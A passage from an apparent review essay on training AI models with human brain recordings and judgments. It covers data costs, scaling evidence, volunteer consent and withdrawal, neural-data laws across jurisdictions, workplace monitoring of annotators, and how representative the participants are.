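- **A substitute signal that preserves everything except the human contribution.** Shuffled recordings are a minimum. Pixel similarities, or the activity of another network, are a tougher test.
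- **Preference labels that cost the same to collect.** Otherwise a gain may only show that more human data is better than less.
- **New stimuli, new people and a new task.** The researchers should choose layers, penalties and features before they look at the test data.
- **A measure of human-likeness chosen in advance.** If the claim is about which model is most human-like, a model-recovery simulation should show that the measure can pick the right one, and predictions should run in both directions.
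- **A direct test of the claimed benefit.** For adversarial robustness, that means attacks at least as strong as AutoAttack. For value alignment, it means new value judgments and choices with consequences, which none of the comparisons across existing models included.

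## What the data cost, and what consent and law require

A fair test of any human signal compares it with preference labels collected on the same budget. Prices vary with the country, the equipment and the participants' expertise, but they mostly depend on how long each answer takes and what an hour costs. For illustration, the table below assumes round figures of $15 an hour for an online participant, $100 for EEG and $600 for fMRI, with the participant's pay included in the last two. American universities commonly charge researchers several hundred dollars an hour for a scanner.

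| Signal | Time per answer | Cost per answer | Answers for $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity judgment | 5 seconds | 2 cents | 480,000 |
| Preference label | 2 minutes | 50 cents | 20,000 |
| Preference label with EEG | 2 minutes | $3.33 | 3,000 |
| Preference label with fMRI | 2 minutes | $20 | 500 |

In the last two rows, an annotator reads and compares two answers while a device records brain activity, much as Donoso proposes. On these figures, a scan would have to make a label 40 times as useful to be worth the money. The ratio is smaller when annotators are expensive. If a doctor charges $150 an hour, a plain label costs $5 and a label with fMRI costs about $25, so the scan only has to make the label five times as useful.

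Donoso accepts that neuroimaging data are expensive and suggests saving them for a few high-value steps in training. This makes sense, but someone would first have to find out which steps those are.

### Why similarity judgments become expensive

One similarity judgment is cheap, but the number of possible judgments grows quickly with the number of items. A set of n items has n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triplets, so doubling n roughly quadruples the pairs and multiplies the triplets by about eight.

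| Items | Pairs | Triplets | Cost of asking each triplet once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,225 | 19,600 | $408 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 166 million | $3.5 million |
| 1,854 (THINGS) | 1.7 million | 1.06 billion | $22 million |

Researchers can ask only a small sample of these questions because the answers are related. If people find a fox similar to a cat, and a cat similar to a lynx, they will probably find a fox fairly similar to a lynx. Suppose 50 numbers are enough to describe each THINGS picture, for example how animal-like, metallic or edible it is. Describing the whole set then takes 92,700 numbers, and the 4.7 million answers in THINGS provide about 50 answers per number. At two cents apiece, those answers would cost about $98,000 instead of $22 million.

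Random sampling still covers closely related items poorly. If 30 of the 1,854 pictures show birds, 4.7 million random triplets will include only about 18 that compare three birds. Asking about every bird triplet once would cost $85, so researchers who know which distinctions matter can fill such gaps cheaply.

A surrogate model reduces the cost further by answering in people's place. AligNet's teacher answered ten million triplets, which would have cost about $200,000 to collect from people. However, different people's careless errors tend to cancel out, whereas a surrogate that mistakes bats for birds will do so in every triplet. A student model trained on its answers will learn the mistake, and collecting more answers from the surrogate won't correct it.

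The sensible precaution is to keep asking people about a sample of the cases in which developers will use the surrogate. A researcher could collect 400 new answers for about $8, enough to estimate the surrogate's rate of agreement with people to within five percentage points. This check matters most if developers have applied the surrogate to a new subject, such as moving from objects to moral acts.

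### How much data exists and how gains grow

Public datasets of judgments and choices include thousands of people, most of whom gave a few hundred answers each. Public brain datasets usually include few people, and the largest ones contain many hours of recordings from each person.

| Dataset | Signal | People | Amount per person | Different stimuli or tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| THINGS odd-one-out | Similarity judgments | 12,340 | About 380 answers | 1,854 pictures |
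| Psych-101 | Choices | 60,092 | About 180 choices | 160 experiments |
| EEG data used by Guo and colleagues | EEG | 10 | 16,540 photographs | 16,540 photographs |
| Natural Scenes Dataset | fMRI | 8 | 30–40 sessions | 9,000–10,000 photographs per person |
| Podcast data used by Moussa and colleagues | fMRI | 8 | 6.4 hours | 27 stories |
| Moral judgments of harm | fMRI | 39 | 33 minutes | 60 short stories |

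The moral dataset contains about 21 hours of scans in total. Scanning 39 more people would double that for about $13,000, but the money would be better spent scanning people as they read new stories.

*Brain-Informed Fine-Tuning of Language Models Leads to More Powerful and Generalizable Models* (Bilgin, St-Laurent and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence on scaling. The researchers used scans of six people watching the first six seasons of *Friends* and kept the third season for testing. They froze the weights of one version of GPT-2 and fitted only a linear map to the scans. In another version, they also fine-tuned the last six layers using small adapters.

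The frozen version's predictions of brain activity stopped improving after about ten hours of training data. The fine-tuned version's predictions were still improving in large parts of the cortex at 20 hours, the most tested. The fine-tuned version also did better than the frozen one on scans of people watching films. A third version, trained from random weights on the scans alone, did worse than the fine-tuned one, so 20 hours of brain data did not replace ordinary pretraining.

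Fine-tuning on the scans alone made GPT-2 much worse at predicting text, so Bilgin and colleagues had to keep training it on next-word prediction as well. They measured predictions of brain activity, so their curve doesn't show how many hours of scans would improve a model's moral judgment. No published curve appears to show that. If doubling the hours slightly improved brain prediction but not moral judgment, the extra scans would be a waste of money for value alignment.

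### A volunteer whose scans train a commercial model

Suppose a student, Lena, volunteers for a study like Koster-Hale's. She lies in a scanner for half an hour, reads about people who harm others, and rates how much blame they deserve. Her consent form allows the university to share her data with other researchers. The lab removes her name and posts her scans online. Years later, a company downloads them and uses them to train the reward model for a commercial chatbot.

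Lena gave something close to broad consent, which means agreeing to future research without knowing exactly what it will involve. The case for broad consent is reasonable, because nobody can list every useful future study, and contacting thousands of former volunteers is expensive and would miss those who have moved. Public brain data also made many of the experiments above possible. But Lena could easily have taken "other researchers" to mean university scientists, while the laboratory's lawyers took it to include any company with a research department.

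The Common Rule, the American regulations for human research, applies mainly to federally funded studies. If researchers remove the identifying details, others can generally reuse the data without asking participants again, and current consent forms must say whether this might happen. Where relevant, forms must also say that biological samples may be used for profit, but they don't have to say the same about scans.

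Removing names protects Lena's privacy but doesn't address other objections she may have. She may not want to help build a chatbot that persuades people to buy things, even if nobody learns that she took part. A better consent form would ask separately about academic reuse, public release and commercial AI training. Some volunteers would refuse commercial training, so the dataset for it would be smaller and possibly less representative, but everyone in it would have agreed to that use.

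Removing a volunteer's name from her data may not keep her anonymous. A structural MRI scan, which researchers usually take alongside fMRI, includes the shape of the face. Schwarz and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic reported in 2019 that face-recognition software matched photographs of 70 of 84 volunteers to the right scans. Laboratories can delete the face before sharing a scan, but the brain itself is also distinctive. The Colorado General Assembly extended the state's privacy law to brain data in *House Bill 24-1058* (2024), finding that such data always contain information that may link them to a person.

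To recognise Lena from her brain activity alone, someone would need a second recording with her name on it, and few people have one outside a hospital or laboratory. The risk is also lower for data that researchers have averaged heavily, such as the 1,024-region version that Karpov and colleagues used. It will grow if many people buy EEG headsets and the companies keep the recordings.

Lena also can't choose what the scanner records. She could leave a question blank on a questionnaire about blame, but a scan might show a tumour or another medical condition she didn't know about. In Koster-Hale's study, the autistic participants' scans differed from the others' only on average, and the difference was far too small to diagnose anyone from a scan. A company with more data and better methods might infer more.

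Donoso expects old brain recordings to become more valuable as researchers find new signals in them. That is a sound reason to keep the data, but it also means Lena could not have known what she was sharing. Cathy Kipp, who sponsored Colorado's law, made the same point to KFF Health News when she asked what people will be able to read in five years from data collected today.

### Withdrawal after training

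If Lena changes her mind, the laboratory can delete her scans from its website, but not the copies others have downloaded. Deleting a scan also doesn't change a model that has already learned from it. The company would have to retrain the reward model without her data, then retrain the chatbot, because the chatbot learned from that reward model's scores. Approximate methods for removing one person's influence need less computation, but it is hard to check that they have worked.

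Storing what a model learns from each person separately can make withdrawal easier. Moussa and colleagues tuned a separate copy of their speech model for each participant, so deleting one person's copy removes everything the model learned from that person. A company could do something similar by keeping each person's contribution in a separate adapter. Deleting an adapter is no longer enough once the company has merged the adapters or used their predictions to train something else, so the company would have to set a deadline for withdrawal and tell volunteers what happens after it.

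If the right to withdraw depended on having a measurable influence on the finished chatbot, nobody would have it, because each of the 39 people probably has too little influence to measure. A withdrawal deadline before training starts seems a better compromise than a promise the company can't keep.

### Neural data law in the United States

The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law. Antonopoulos, in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy*, explains that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive uses of neural data, but it has to judge them case by case and can't directly regulate medical devices. If the company had promised Lena to use her scans only for academic research, the FTC could treat the chatbot as evidence of deception, but it would have a harder case if the company had made no promise.

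Senators Schumer, Cantwell and Markey introduced the Management of Individuals' Neural Data (MIND) Act in September 2025. It would direct the FTC to study neural data and recommend rules, so it would not itself give Lena new rights. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

States have moved faster. Five had neural data laws by mid-2026 (Pluribus News, 2026), and Delaware became the sixth in September. The table compares the first four, using definitions from Colorado's act, the Montana Legislature's *SB 163* (2025), Baker McKenzie (2024) on California, and Moore & Van Allen's *Connecticut Data Privacy Act Updates Go Into Effect This Year* (2026).

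| State | In force | Neural data means measurements of | Main protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | August 2024 | The brain, spinal cord and other nerves | Consent before use |
| California | January 2025 | The same, excluding inferences from non-neural data | Right to limit use |
| Montana | October 2025 | The same, excluding effects such as pupil dilation and movement | Consent, with separate consent for new uses |
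| Connecticut | July 2026 | The brain and spinal cord only | No sale without consent |

EEG fits all four definitions, and fMRI probably does too, although it measures nerve activity only indirectly, through blood oxygen. Gaze, mouse movements and response times fall outside the definitions in California and Montana, even if a company uses them to infer the same preference it might infer from EEG. Some bills from 2026 would count such inferences as neural data and others would not, according to Morrison Foerster's *Emerging Trends as Neural Data Legislation Gains Momentum Across the States*. Treating behavioral and brain data differently is hard to justify if the aim is to protect what people think, but a law covering every inference about mental states would apply to most online advertising.

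Colorado's law has a more basic ambiguity. It protects "biological data", which it defines as data used or intended to be used for identification, and then adds that biological data include neural data. If neural data must also meet that definition, the law doesn't cover a company that trains a chatbot on Lena's scans without trying to identify her.

Montana's law looks the most helpful to Lena. A company needs her separate consent to use her neural data beyond the original purpose, and further consent that names the recipient before it passes the data to a third party. She can also have her data deleted. But legislators added neural data to a genetic privacy law without changing whom that law covers (Morrison Foerster, 2025). The law still applies only to companies that sell genetic tests to consumers or handle genetic data, so a headset maker or AI company that does neither has no duties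 under it. The law also has exceptions for research, and volunteers in clinical trials can lose their rights of access and deletion if the consent form includes a warning about this.

Vermont has passed two laws relevant to neural data. The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to neurological rights and the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) recognises a right to "mental and neural data privacy" but does not define the terms or place any duties on businesses. The enacted version does not let individuals sue, although Cooley (2026) had reported that the bill would. The second law is a general privacy act that takes effect in January 2028. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Perseverance Pays Off for Vermont Privacy Efforts* (2026) explains that covered businesses will need people's consent to process neural data, with an exception for some public-interest research.

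Delaware's law takes effect in January 2027 and also requires opt-in consent for neural data. The law treats inferences from other data as sensitive when a business uses them to reveal a sensitive category, according to Delaware News' *Governor Meyer Signed Historic Data Privacy Legislation*.

Connecticut now requires businesses to disclose in their privacy notices whether they use personal data to train large language models, and Vermont will do so from 2028, according to Venable's *2026 Mid-Year State Privacy Law Update* (2026). In California, people could previously ask a business to delete only the information it had collected from them. A new law, SB 923, extends this to information the business collected about them from elsewhere, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). That is Lena's situation, since the company got her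 scans from a website.

She would still face an obstacle, because privacy laws generally exempt data that a business can't reasonably link to a person, and the company would argue that it doesn't know which scans are hers. So the better the laboratory anonymised her data, the less control she has over them. State laws also regulate the data rather than the AI built on them, as Sean Pauzauskie of the Neurorights Foundation told KFF Health News.

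### Europe, Chile and UNESCO

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives extra protection to health data and to biometric data used to identify people. It doesn't mention brain data, but the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that data can also qualify by revealing a sensitive fact indirectly, and many brain recordings would probably qualify on that basis. To use recordings that qualify, a company needs explicit consent or another exception, such as the one for scientific research. The GDPR's preamble allows privately funded work to count as research, but a court might not accept that training a commercial chatbot does.

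The preamble also lets people consent to an area of research before its exact purpose is known, so Europe allows broad consent within limits. If Lena withdrew her consent, the training already done would remain lawful, but she could ask the company to erase her data, again with an exception for research.

It is less clear whether Lena could demand changes to the model. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates national regulators, said that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. Regulators have to check whether someone could extract the data from it, and they can order a company to delete a model that it trained unlawfully. But in September 2025, the Court of Justice held that coded data might not count as personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable way to identify the people. A company that had Lena's scans but no key to the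 codes would rely on that ruling. The main argument against it would be that brain data is distinctive enough to identify her.

Chile's courts have gone furthest in protecting neural data. The country amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had promoted the amendment, bought an EEG headset from the American company Emotiv. He found that Emotiv stored his recordings in its cloud and that he could not export them without a paid licence. Emotiv argued that he had accepted its terms and that it used only anonymised data for research. In August 2023, Chile's Supreme Court ordered Emotiv to delete his data, holding that consent to use a device does not imply consent to research, even with anonymised data.

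That reasoning would help Lena more than any of the American laws, because it requires her consent for a new use of her data even if nobody can identify her. But rulings in Chile formally bind only the parties to a case, and Lena's situation differs from Girardi's because he was a customer and she agreed to some research from the start.

In November 2025, UNESCO's 194 member states adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, the first global standard in this area. The concerns in the accompanying material extend beyond neural data to other data that can reveal mental states, so gaze and response times are less likely to be overlooked than under California's definition. The recommendation is not legally binding, but it is addressed to companies and research organisations as well as governments, according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog. Its immediate use is probably as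 a model for ethics committees and for countries writing their own laws.

### Recording annotators at work

Lena could walk away from the study, but an annotator who depends on the work for rent may not feel free to refuse a headset, especially if EEG sessions pay more or the company gives them to its most reliable workers. The employer could also use the recordings for other purposes. For example, a manager could use the confidence signals that Donoso would use to weight labels to track when each worker's attention drifts during the day.

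UNESCO's recommendation warns against using neurotechnology to monitor employees and calls for explicit consent, according to Digital Watch's *UNESCO adopts first global ethical framework for neurotechnology*. California went further with AB 1883, which Governor Newsom signed on September 30, 2026. The law bars employers from using AI-based surveillance tools on employees to collect neural data or infer their emotional state, with a penalty of up to $500 per violation. The final text is on GovBuddy's bill-tracking page, *AB 1883* (2026).

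The law has no exception for employees who agree. It defines a surveillance tool as almost any device that collects data about employees, so an AI company in California probably could not put EEG headsets on its staff and decode their reactions to a chatbot's answers. The company might be able to record independent contractors, who may not count as employees, or record staff with equipment that uses no AI during the recording. Both distinctions seem poorly chosen, since contractors often have less bargaining power than staff, and a company could run the AI decoder on the recordings afterwards.

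Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act defines emotion recognition as relying on biometric data, which include physiological characteristics, so EEG almost certainly counts. Consent is no defence either, and fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

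It is harder to say what counts as an emotion. The Act's preamble lists satisfaction and amusement as emotions but excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. A decoder that estimates how satisfied an annotator is with an answer would therefore probably be illegal, while one that detects tiredness would probably be legal. A decoder that detects the brain's response to a mistake, as in Kim's robot experiment, might also be legal, since noticing a mistake isn't clearly an emotion. The ban is most likely to cover the brain responses most relevant to values.

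Mouse movements and gaze are also biometric data if a system analyses how a particular person moves. The same ban would apply to a company that used them to infer satisfaction at work. Predicting which of two answers an annotator will choose is easier to defend, because a choice is not an emotion, but a regulator might not accept that distinction. Experiments outside the workplace avoid the ban, and the Act exempts systems developed solely for scientific research. A university could therefore use volunteers to test methods that a company could not use on its staff.

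### Whose judgments and brains

Most of these signals come from a narrow group of people, many of them English speakers in rich Western countries. The group is even narrower for brain recordings. People with some metal implants can't have MRI scans, many fMRI studies exclude left-handed people, and standard EEG caps work less well on thick, tightly curled hair. Many patients with electrodes inside the brain have epilepsy.

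Eight participants may be enough to make an image classifier more robust, because healthy people's early visual areas work in broadly the same way, but eight are far too few to represent what people value. If one person in ten holds some moral view, there is a 43% chance that none of eight randomly chosen people holds it. With 200 randomly chosen people the chance is practically zero, but 200 volunteers from one university could still miss views that are common elsewhere.

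Collecting judgments from a representative sample is affordable, but recording brain activity from one is very expensive. On the figures above, an hour of preference labels from each of 1,000 people would cost $15,000 in pay, and an hour of fMRI from each would cost $600,000. Thirty hours of fMRI from each, in line with what Mineault and colleagues recommend, would cost $18 million, not including the cost of recruiting participants in different countries or translating the material. Researchers with a smaller budget have to choose between recording a few people for many hours each and recording many people briefly.

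Choosing the few people carefully doesn't solve the problem. Mineault and colleagues consider copying an exemplary mind, such as Gandhi's, and conclude that even this would raise difficult philosophical questions. Somebody would have to decide who is exemplary, and people with different values would pick different minds. Surveys have a milder version of this difficulty. Somebody still has to decide which population to sample and how to weigh disagreements, but thousands of people can answer and others can check the weights.

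Researchers could reduce the problem by using each signal only for conclusions it can support. For example, they could scan a few people to study how the brain distinguishes intention from accident, then ask a large and varied sample how much that distinction should matter. People in different societies may all recognize that a harm was accidental and still disagree about how much blame the person deserves. A model trained on averaged brain data from eight people would learn one answer to that question, and calling it "human values" would hide the fact that it came from those eight people.
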